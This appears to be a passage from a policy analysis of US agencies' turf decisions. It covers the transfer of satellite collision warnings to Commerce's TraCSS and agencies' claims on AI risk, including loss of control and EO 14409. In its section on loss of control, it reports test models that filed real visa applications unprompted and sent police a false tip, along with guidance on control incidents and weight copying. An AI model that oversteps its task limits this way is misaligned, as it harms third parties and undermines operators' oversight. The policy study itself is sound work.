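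The US military built its tracking network to watch for missiles and foreign satellites. On February 10, 2009, a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, collided with a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, and the collision produced about 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. At the time, the military checked only a small set of high-priority satellites for possible collisions, which did not include Iridium 33. A public forecast, based on less precise data, was that the two satellites would miss each other by almost 600 meters.

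The military soon expanded its checks to roughly 1,000 working satellites. In October 2009 Congress wrote into law the department's authority to share tracking data with companies and foreign governments.

The work has grown since then. There were about 2,800 active satellites in 2020 (National Academy of Public Administration, *Space Traffic Management*, 2020). By 2026 there were more than 14,000, along with about 40,000 tracked pieces of debris wider than ten centimeters (Tsyrulneva, *Space situational awareness in Southeast Asia*, 2026). The number of pairs that could collide grows faster than the number of satellites. A thousand satellites form about 500,000 pairs, while 14,000 form about 98 million, nearly 200 times as many. Most pairs orbit at different heights and never come close, but operators still have to act on many warnings. SpaceX reported that its Starlink satellites made nearly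 50,000 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to May 2024, or about 270 a day.

### What did the department give away, and what did it keep?

Trump signed the White House's *Space Policy Directive-3* in 2018. Under the directive, the Commerce Department would provide safety data and services to the public, while the Defense Department would maintain the authoritative catalog of space objects (Office of Space Commerce's *President Signs Space Traffic Management Policy*). The military was therefore giving up a public service while keeping the tracking network of radars and telescopes that the service depended on.

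Officials said that the transfer would let the military concentrate on threats. Vice President Mike Pence gave this reason in April 2018, when he announced the coming directive. General John Hyten, who led US Strategic Command, supported the change at a House hearing the week Trump signed the directive. Breaking Defense's *Appropriators restore funding for Commerce's TraCSS spacewatch effort* (2025) similarly describes the aim as freeing the department to monitor possible threats from adversaries in orbit. Officers have less time for that monitoring when they are helping foreign companies' satellites avoid debris.

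President Trump issued the directive, but Defense officials had supported a transfer before he took office. *Report Recommends Civil Agency for Space Traffic Management*, an article from late 2016, mentions that they did so at an industry event that October.

The department's later spending also fits the reason it gave. It still wanted to know where everything in orbit was, even though it did not want to run a warning service for everyone. In October 2026, the Space Force chose six space-tracking companies for a new commercial reserve (Albon 2026, *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet*). The next month, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement of a conditional $150 million loan to LeoLabs, which runs space radars.

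### Why did Commerce get the job instead of the FAA?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was the first agency to seek the work publicly. It already licensed commercial launches and reentries, and in 2016 its officials spent months talking about gradually taking over from the military. Representative Jim Bridenstine, who sat on the Armed Services and Science committees, supported the idea.

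The Trump administration chose Commerce's small Office of Space Commerce instead. Many people thought NASA, the FAA or even the Defense Department would be better, according to Government Executive's *Managing Space Traffic in an Increasingly Congested Orbit* (2020), and Congress was unsure. The administration asked for $10 million for the office in 2020, mainly for space traffic work. SpaceNews reports that appropriators rejected the request and added $500,000 to the office's $1.8 million budget for an independent study of which agency should do the work.

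The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises the government on management, carried out the study. It interviewed more than 100 people and compared four candidates: the Commerce office, the FAA's office for commercial space, NASA and the Defense Department. NASA and Defense had expressed no interest in serving commercial operators. The academy scored the candidates on their skills, expected support from their departments, and how closely they matched an ideal way of working.

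In August 2020, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended giving the job to the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce. It was impressed by the department's experience with large datasets, such as those of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which then housed the office. It also wanted the FAA to concentrate on regulating launches, which were increasing quickly.

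The academy also liked that the office saw its role "principally as a data management function" rather than as managing traffic. Commerce was therefore claiming a limited part of an open-ended problem. It could count the operators it served and the warnings it sent, but it was not promising to keep orbits uncrowded or prevent every collision. The academy wanted Congress to go further and let the office make rules for activities in orbit that existing licenses did not cover.

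The academy chose Commerce partly because it defined the ideal agency as a collaborative coordinator with "a light touch", a description that fit Commerce's plans better than the FAA's record as a regulator. It acknowledged that others might weigh the criteria differently. The study gave Congress an independent reason to accept the administration's choice, but it came more than two years after the directive.

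### How much money did Commerce get?

The office's budget rose quickly once Congress accepted that Commerce should do the work.

| Fiscal year | Budget for the whole office |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.8 million |
| 2020 | $2.3 million, including $500,000 for the study |
| 2021 | $10 million |
| 2022 | $16 million |
| 2023 | $70 million |
| 2024 | $65 million |
| 2025 | $65 million |
| 2026 | $52.5 million |

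A leadership gap added to the delay caused by money problems. The office went 15 months without a permanent head after Biden became president, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Appropriators Retain Funding for NOAA's TraCSS Space Traffic System*. It still met a September 30, 2024, deadline to start testing its Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) with a small group of operators.

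The second Trump administration then tried to end the program that the first had created. Government layoffs in early 2025 included the manager of TraCSS, Dmitry Poisik, but NOAA rehired him several days later (The Space Review). A letter published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu cites reports that the White House budget office was limiting the program's parent office to $37 million of its $65 million that year. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested only $10 million and proposed canceling TraCSS, arguing that the system was years behind schedule and that private companies could provide the same services.

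The space industry mostly disagreed. The Commercial Space Federation (2025) told appropriators that it was "extremely concerned", even though it was also writing on behalf of companies that sell tracking data. Under the plan for TraCSS, the government would provide basic warnings for free and companies would sell more advanced services, so these companies did not necessarily see TraCSS as a competitor. Congress kept the program going with $52.5 million for the office, although Commerce missed its earlier target of making the first version fully operational by January 2026.

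The administration tried again in April 2026. SpaceNews' *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS* reports that the administration asked for $11 million for fiscal 2027 and proposed cutting 16 positions. Commerce would preserve the test version "for historical reference" while it considered a new structure, possibly paid for by user fees. A December 2025 executive order had already removed the 2018 directive's requirement that safety information be free. Fees could weaken the system if some operators refused to pay, because a collision involving one of their satellites would also endanger everyone else's.

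In May the House Appropriations Committee approved $50 million for the office. The fiscal year began on October 1, but Congress had still not finished the bill on November 12, when Senate appropriators released their version (SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026)).

### Is TraCSS working?

TraCSS works better than one might expect from its budget history. In April 2026 it had 35 pilot users, who operated 10,696 satellites, or about three-quarters of those in orbit (SpaceNews' *House bill restores funding for TraCSS*). It had 62 users by a House hearing that summer and more than 70 in August. An unnamed industry source told FedScoop that the system was essentially operational and it was unclear why Commerce did not say so (*Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*).

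Budget uncertainty is the most likely reason TraCSS remains in pilot mode. *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026) gives this explanation. If Commerce declared the system operational, more operators would rely on it, and shutting it down would be harder to defend. At the House hearing, the office's director, Taylor Jordan, said the office was still considering whether the government or a contractor should own the system. Companies were waiting for the decision.

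Meanwhile, SpaceX has started to offer what the administration said private companies could provide. In August, SmallSat News (2026) reported that other operators could send their satellites' positions and planned maneuvers to SpaceX's Stargaze service and get free collision warnings. The service supports the administration's argument, but it also leaves operators dependent on a company that competes with many of them.

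Stargaze still relies partly on the government. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026) relays a Breaking Defense report that SpaceX agreed to share its observations in exchange for access to a highly accurate military catalog. Other tracking companies worried that the deal would hurt their business. The Space Force said its exchanges with companies used controlled but unclassified information. If the report is right, the military can trade access to its catalog for data it wants, which gives it another reason to keep the catalog while giving up the warning service.

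### Did the Pentagon give up any of its budget?

The Defense Department was happy to give up space traffic management, but it does not seem to have lost much money by doing so. The transfer is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against Niskanen's theory that officials want the largest budget they can get. The department kept the sensors and the catalog, which are the expensive parts of the work, and Commerce paid for TraCSS with new appropriations, not with money taken from the Pentagon.

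Even a full transfer of funds would have been tiny by the Pentagon's standards. The Commerce office's highest annual funding, $70 million in fiscal 2023, was less than 0.01 percent of what the Defense Department requested for that year. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because it is unclear how much the Pentagon spent on civil warnings.

If Congress was not paying extra for civil warnings, Niskanen's model can therefore explain the transfer as an agency dropping an unfunded task. The food stamp case is much stronger evidence against the model, because far more of that agency's budget was at stake. The transfer mainly counts against the cruder view that agencies try to keep every task they have.

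Wilson's theory explains more of the details. Warning foreign and commercial operators was far from the military's mission and brought the Defense Department many outside customers. The Commerce Department was also unlikely to become a serious rival, because it would depend on the military's catalog. Dunleavy's model fits less well. Senior officials handed off a routine service, as he would expect, but they kept the equally routine work of running radars and telescopes around the clock. Closeness to the mission better predicts what they kept.

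The department may also have given up the job partly for fear of being blamed if it missed a collision between two commercial satellites. But it could not expect to escape all the blame, since a mistake in the catalog could still cause a missed warning after the transfer.

The department wanted to give up collision warning even though it was already a bounded task. Agencies therefore seem to prefer bounded work mainly when it serves their mission.

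### Why was a willing recipient not enough?

The Agriculture Department could not get rid of food stamps. The Defense Department had an easier task in giving up space traffic management, because two agencies wanted the work and the president approved the transfer. But more than eight years later, it still had not fully handed over the service.

Congress funds the Defense and Commerce Departments through different appropriations bills. Any savings at the Pentagon would appear in the defense bill, while TraCSS has to compete for money with NASA, the Justice Department and the rest of Commerce in another. The appropriators who fund TraCSS therefore would not get the savings from the transfer.
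Choosing the FAA would have created the same problem, because a third bill funds the Transportation Department.

The military also can't easily stop issuing collision warnings before Commerce is ready. Debris from a commercial collision could destroy military satellites, so the department has its own reason to keep warning operators who have no other reliable source. While the old service continues, the White House and Congress can more easily put off a decision about TraCSS.

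The Defense Department could have made the transfer more secure by offering to pay for Commerce's system until it was fully running. That would also have tested Niskanen's theory better, because it would have shown whether the department's leaders were willing to give up money as well as work.

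## Which AI risks have US agencies claimed since 2023, and which have they left?

The Commerce Department took on AI model testing while it was still taking over satellite collision warnings. Other agencies also took on parts of AI risk, nearly all of them similar to work they already did. Loss of control over AI was unlike any agency's usual work, and no agency has taken responsibility for preventing it, though three published joint guidance on a limited version of it in October 2026.

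### What did the 2023 order assign?

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 set more than 100 requirements for federal agencies, according to GAO. NIST had to write guidelines for testing the most capable models. The Energy Department had to build tools for judging whether a model could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to assess how AI could endanger critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Companies training the largest models had to report their plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The order only encouraged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to use its existing powers, because presidents at the time did not normally give orders to independent commissions.

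The order covered models that could seriously threaten security, such as models that evade human control through deception. It made loss of control a reason to demand information from companies, but gave no agency the job of preventing it.

President Trump's repeal of the order in January 2025 ended the companies' duty to report. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but had not finalized it. The repeal also removed the original legal basis for the AI center at Commerce. Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies*, a guide to agencies' AI work around 2024, traces NIST's authority to set up the center to Biden's order. Agencies whose AI work was based on older statutes lost much less.

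### Which agencies claimed their part?

The NSA made the clearest early claim when it announced an AI Security Center in September 2023, a month before Biden's order. NSA (2025) describes the center as a focal point for securing AI in national security systems and in the companies that supply the military. The agency already protected those systems from hackers, so the center extended its existing work.

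The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an AI roadmap two weeks after the order. The agency planned to help protect AI systems from attack, and to protect infrastructure from attackers who use AI. The order had assigned some of this work to CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, so the roadmap was partly a claim to new work and partly a plan for carrying out an assignment.

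Biden's order gave the Energy Department its role in testing, but in 2024 the department also proposed a much larger program of AI for science and national security, which would have needed new funding from Congress. BIS mostly carried out presidents' decisions about which chips and technology foreign buyers could receive.

| Agency | Part of the risk | Claimed or assigned | Fit with existing mission | New money or staff | Bounded or open-ended |
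|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI center at Commerce | Testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Assigned | Close to NIST's measurement work | New office; up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Mostly bounded |
| NSA | Securing AI in national security systems | Claimed | Close | New center; budget is secret | In between |
| CISA | Attacks on AI systems, and attacks on infrastructure that use AI | Both | Close | No separate figure | In between |
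| Energy | Testing models for nuclear and other weapons dangers | Assigned; claimed a larger program | Close for nuclear weapons | $5 million requested for its emerging technology office | Bounded |
| Homeland Security, apart from CISA | AI risks to infrastructure; misuse for weapons | Assigned | Fairly close | $9.3 million requested for its chief AI officer | In between |
| BIS | Who may receive chips and models | Mostly assigned | Close | Request for all its work 17 percent above its 2023 budget | Bounded |
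| FTC | Harm to consumers and misleading claims | Claimed | Close | Small technology office opened in 2023 | Bounded |

The figures for Energy, Homeland Security and BIS come from the Future of Life Institute. They are requests for fiscal 2025, not money that Congress provided.

Every agency's role is at least fairly close to its existing mission, as Wilson and Halperin would expect. But presidents tend to give work to agencies that already do something similar, so the rows for assigned work could look the same even if the agencies had no preferences. The NSA's center and the FTC's inquiries are better evidence of what agencies want, because both agencies seem to have acted first.

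### How did the AI center's remit change?

Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed his order. The order had given NIST testing work without requiring an institute, so the department had some choice about how to carry out that work. The Biden administration requested $82.7 million for the institute in fiscal 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. That is about eight times the maximum Congress allowed the center in fiscal 2026.

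In a national security memorandum signed in October 2024, Biden called on the institute to test whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. He also wanted it to test for two dangers closer to loss of control: models carrying out malicious behavior autonomously and models automating the development of other dangerous models. The next month, the institute and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that included tasks in improving other machine-learning systems.

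In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new remit. CIO Dive quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reproduced the remit. The center was to focus on "demonstrable risks", as it still does, assess foreign AI systems, promote American standards abroad and oppose foreign rules that it considered burdensome.

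The remit's examples were cyber, biological and chemical dangers, all of which were already in the 2024 memorandum. It left out two of the memorandum's other dangers, autonomous malicious behavior and automated AI development. The center may still test for both, but a focus on demonstrable risks favors dangers that testers can already show, and the worst forms of loss of control have not happened.

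On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*, it replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, throughout the executive branch. SI here means AI in general, not only systems that outperform people. The center was therefore renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its remit on NIST's website is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the new name did not widen its job.

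### Sharing the tests through TRAINS

No single agency had all the knowledge needed to test AI models. NIST's staff can measure how well a model answers physics questions, for example, but judging whether an answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon requires secret knowledge that the Energy Department holds.

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to pool agencies' expertise on AI's national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first partners as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. Members would lend experts and equipment, develop tests together and run joint exercises to try to draw dangerous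 behavior out of models.

The institute was a weaker kind of lead agency. The announcement mentions no separate budget for the taskforce and no power over the members' staff. This may matter less than for a true orphan issue, because the taskforce divided the work into subjects that already belonged to particular agencies. Its list covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The list ends with "and more", so the members could add loss of control, but none of them would consider it their specialty.

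TRAINS continued after the administration that created it left office, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies. Agencies therefore seem to find it useful, although belonging to a taskforce takes little effort and the number of members doesn't measure how many tests they have run together.

### Has any agency taken responsibility for loss of control?

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic had set the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there without being told to. The department processed none of the applications.

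*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the first action of the new Super Intelligence Force, which told developers to notify the government immediately of such incidents. About a week later, on October 16, the AI center, CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center (apparently the 2023 center under a new name) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. This is the closest any agency has come to claiming the risk of loss of control.

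It defines a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set for its task or for human oversight. An event does not count if its primary cause is an outsider tricking the agent into misbehaving. An event inside a company's own computers can count even if it affects nobody else. A *near-miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

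CISA used a narrower definition in 2024, when it ran an exercise on AI incidents with more than 50 experts. The definition, as quoted by SecurityWeek, covers the standard concerns of cybersecurity, namely threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems and the systems connected to them. The visa applications might not have qualified, since the State Department said that nothing had compromised its systems. The 2026 guidance addresses this by distinguishing control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cyberattacks, in which a computer system or its data is the target.

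The three agencies still approached the new problem with a familiar routine, as Allison's organizational-process model would predict. The practices they recommend follow the usual stages of handling a cyber incident, from preparation to reporting, and refer throughout to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework. The agencies advise companies to restrict agents' network access, look for ways an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and build mechanisms to shut agents down quickly. The examples in the NSA's press release are even closer to that agency's own work. All three involve networks, stolen data or compromised computers, while the joint document also mentions agents that operate machinery or spend money without permission.

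The agencies thus turned an open-ended risk into a more limited task. They can publish practices, collect reports and count incidents. Companies remain responsible for prevention, and nobody has settled how to measure success. The guidance calls for companies to set up their own severity scores and lists scoring as an area for future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, which also put off deciding how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

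Responsibility within the government is also divided. The guidance sets up channels for reporting incidents to NIST, the NSA and CISA. But the Force asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design the system through which companies will report, even though the AI center's remit makes it the companies' primary point of contact. Reports also depend on companies noticing what their models do. Hoefer mentions another Anthropic model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. The company didn't detect the tip until late September.

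More may follow from the Force itself. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force will commission a study from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. The Force adopted its charter on October 15, so it has until February 12, 2027, the end of its 120 days, to settle how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. In December it agreed with company leaders on deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)). The Justice Department has its own task force to keep "bad actors" from manipulating the technology, according to Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence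 Task Force*. That is ordinary work for prosecutors and does not cover a model that acts on its own.

Responsibility for AI that automates AI research is even less clear. The 2024 memorandum named a version of this danger, but the center's current remit and the TRAINS list of subjects don't mention it. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead government research on how to understand and control AI systems. This research might help with both risks without making DARPA responsible for either. The House Science Committee's bill would have the AI center assess trends in automated AI research, but Congress has not passed it. An agency could also be studying the subject in secret, or as part of its general work on AI capabilities.

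### The FTC and the power over deceptive practices

The FTC took up AI safety using a power Congress gave it in 1938 to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It is *unfair* if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that harm.

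The commission moved toward the subject gradually. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about AI investments and partnerships, as part of an inquiry into competition. In September 2025 it asked seven companies how their chatbots affect children and teenagers (Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025)). On October 14, 2026, it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

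The request for marketing materials makes sense in a deception case. Suppose a company advertises agents that never go beyond their instructions, but its records show that they have done so hundreds of times. FTC lawyers could argue that the company misled its customers. They would not need to work out how anyone should control AI. Although the danger is open-ended, the case is a bounded task because it would end in a settlement or a ruling.

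The same power would be hard to use in many control incidents. The model that filed the visa applications was still in testing, and no customer obviously lost anything. A company that admitted its models were hard to control might be less likely to face a deception case than one that promised too much, even if its models were more dangerous.

The FTC seems to have claimed this work rather than received it from the Force. Its investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and Trump did not announce the Force until October, though the White House could have encouraged the investigation privately. The FTC may also have a political motive. On October 26, the day Anthropic pitched its shares to investors, the commission demanded testimony from the company's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify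 in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) connects this to Anthropic's warning that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. But the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and demanded testimony from people at other AI companies.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the Force's leaders, so he is asking companies to report incidents promptly while his agency investigates two of them over incidents. Hoefer points out that a candid report could be as useful to a regulator or a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. Unless the government limits how the FTC can use these reports, companies have reason to make them less candid.

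### Avoidance, disbelief, lack of authority or instructions?

Agencies could have left most of loss of control alone for four different reasons, and the evidence for each is uneven.

Avoidance is the hardest to establish. No agency is known to have turned down responsibility for loss of control of AI when it had, or could have gotten, the authority and money to accept it. No legal memo like the one FEMA's lawyer wrote about terrorism has become public.

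Lack of authority explains part of the gap. No statute makes an agency responsible for preventing loss of control, and the AI center cannot compel companies to do anything. But agencies have used existing powers when their leaders wanted to act. The FTC used its authority over deceptive practices. Earlier in 2026, Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos model and the public version, Fable, according to KEYT. Export controls restrict who may receive a model, so they would do little about one that gets around its limits during a company's own tests. But agencies need no new power to issue voluntary guidance, so a lack of authority cannot explain why they waited until October 2026 to publish guidance on control incidents.

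Officials may instead have doubted that the danger was real. The phrase "demonstrable risks" fits that explanation, but Lutnick criticized regulation, not the idea that people could lose control of AI. The incidents of 2026 made it harder to dismiss the danger entirely. An official could still accept that a model had filed visa forms on its own and doubt that any model would ever become impossible to stop. Such an official would support guidance on incidents but see no need for more.

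Instructions from the White House best explain the timing. Lutnick changed the center's remit at the president's direction, and Robles reports that the vice president was still praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation in late September 2026. Once the Force demanded reports of incidents, the joint guidance came out within about a week. The center's remit and legal powers had not changed, so they cannot explain why the guidance came out then. But there were new factors besides the White House's demand. Companies had disclosed a series of incidents, NIST had been discussing how to manage them since May, and the three agencies had probably begun drafting before the Force's first meeting, only a day before publication.

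The fiscal 2028 budget requests should help separate these explanations. If the NSA, CISA or the AI center asks for staff to investigate control incidents without being ordered to, that would be good evidence that it is claiming this risk. If no request appears, the result would be harder to interpret, because the White House budget office can remove a request before Congress sees it.

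## Why did agencies fight over testing frontier AI models in 2026?

In 2026, agencies fought over who would test how well new AI models can break into computers. The AI center at Commerce already did some of this testing, and national security officials in the White House wanted intelligence agencies to do more of it. No agency is known to have fought for responsibility for the broader problem of loss of control over AI.

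### How did Mythos start the dispute?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives to discuss the model, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS.

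The center at Commerce was poorly placed to take charge. In the same month, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that the company had refused to drop contract limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

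On May 5 the center announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. The announcement was gone from NIST's website within days, but an emailed version, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is still available and documents the agreements. The reason for the removal is less certain. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* cites one unnamed person, who said the center had to take the page down while the White House worked out an executive order on AI. The agreements may have continued despite the removal, since two of Transformer's sources said the center was still testing models in July.

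*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, Washington Post) reported that the administration was sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. One unnamed source called the dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* adds that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed a large testing center under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials reportedly objected that companies would be less willing to cooperate with intelligence agencies, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon.

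The Next Web gives no source for the proposal, which was not public at the time. Even if the account is right, it is weak evidence that the intelligence agencies were claiming the work, because the proposal came from a White House office.

The NSA had open support in Congress. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the agency access to the most capable hacking tools. Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was already testing Mythos. Himes's position fits the theory that members of Congress favor agencies their committees oversee.

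### Did Commerce lose at the last minute?

President Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives, but canceled at the last minute. He said he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". David Sacks, who had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March, reportedly played a major part in the delay. According to the Brennan Center, Sacks dropped his opposition after the White House cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. Trump signed the order on June 2.

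Commerce had probably lost its role by May 21, and the final argument was probably about how much the order would burden companies. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the signed text, which does not mention the center, nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. The Next Web reports that the canceled order would have given the center a formal mandate, which would mean that Commerce lost its role during the twelve days before the signing, but The Next Web may have been describing an earlier draft.

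### What does Executive Order 14409 assign?

The table shows who does what under the order, as published in the Federal Register. The "framework" is the voluntary arrangement through which companies give the government early access to their models.

| Office | Clearinghouse for software flaws | Cyber benchmark and framework | Deciding what counts as a covered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads | Shares responsibility | No stated role |
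| NSA | Advises | Shares responsibility | Decides |
| CISA | Advises | Shares responsibility | Advises |
| National Cyber Director | Advises | Advises | Advises |
| Commerce, through NIST | No stated role | Advises | No stated role |

The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that often evaded its operators' limits, would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. The order therefore did not transfer the center's work on biological and chemical dangers to the NSA, and it gave nobody responsibility for loss of control.

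A company can ask whether its model is covered and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize any mandatory license or approval, but a company cannot opt out of the NSA's judgment. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA uses a classified benchmark that companies can't see or contest to decide which models are covered (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order's wording is slightly ambiguous. It could mean that the NSA's director sets only the threshold, but Koopman takes it to include decisions about individual models.

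The order gave the Treasury the job of running a clearinghouse for software flaws. CISA was the more obvious choice because its main job is protecting computer systems, but the Brennan Center reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. CSIS suggests that the Treasury got the job because of the threat to banks and because Bessent had been dealing with AI companies himself.

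Agencies do not seem to have fought over the work for money. The order provided none, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse. The Service also found that the order did not make clear which organizations should do technical work such as building the benchmark.

On June 5, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that added to the NSA's duties. The agency's AI Security Center, alongside the Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, was to help companies protect data centers and advanced AI.

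### How did the center lose influence?

On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings. He asked them to let the center publish as much as possible and work with the NSA (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His letter cites the Journal's story, so it does not independently confirm that anyone gave such an instruction.

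The evidence that the center stopped publishing reports is stronger than the evidence for why it stopped. Members of Congress were asking about the missing reports in August, and the Associated Press reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center had still not resumed publishing. Officials may have worried that hackers would learn from the reports which models to use. That worry would not fully explain a complete halt, because in some reports the center compared Chinese models with American ones and warned about their security flaws.

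If Carpenter is right that agencies gain autonomy by convincing several audiences of their unique abilities, the halt made it harder for the center to gain autonomy, which did more damage than the loss of a few reports. The center had skilled staff, including Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, but it could no longer show outsiders what they had found. Its British counterpart had nearly six times the funding and more visible results. Transformer notes that documents published with Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the center. The NSA depends much less on public reports because its main audiences can read classified ones.

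The center also had little influence over the government's biggest decision about a model that year. On June 12, another Commerce office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The center seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned the government about a way around the models' restrictions.

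Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have had less influence, although his department issued the order. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access. Much of this account comes from unnamed sources, who often favor one side in such struggles.

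The Commerce Department kept some power over frontier models after it lost the lead on testing. Executive Order 14409 left agencies' existing legal authority intact, so Commerce could still use export controls ten days after Trump signed the order. The export control office could act without approval from the center, which had technical knowledge but no power to act.

In October, the White House moved to take more direct control of the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce, but a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage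 the center six months earlier.

That would put the invitation in about April, before the "knife fight" became public. If it happened, Lutnick voluntarily shared control of work that his department was supposedly defending. But a Commerce official had reason to describe a loss of control as an invitation. The Associated Press also relied on unnamed sources, two former officials, when it reported in November that center staff answered informally to a White House office. Some observers worried that politics would affect the center's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

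### What did the NSA want?

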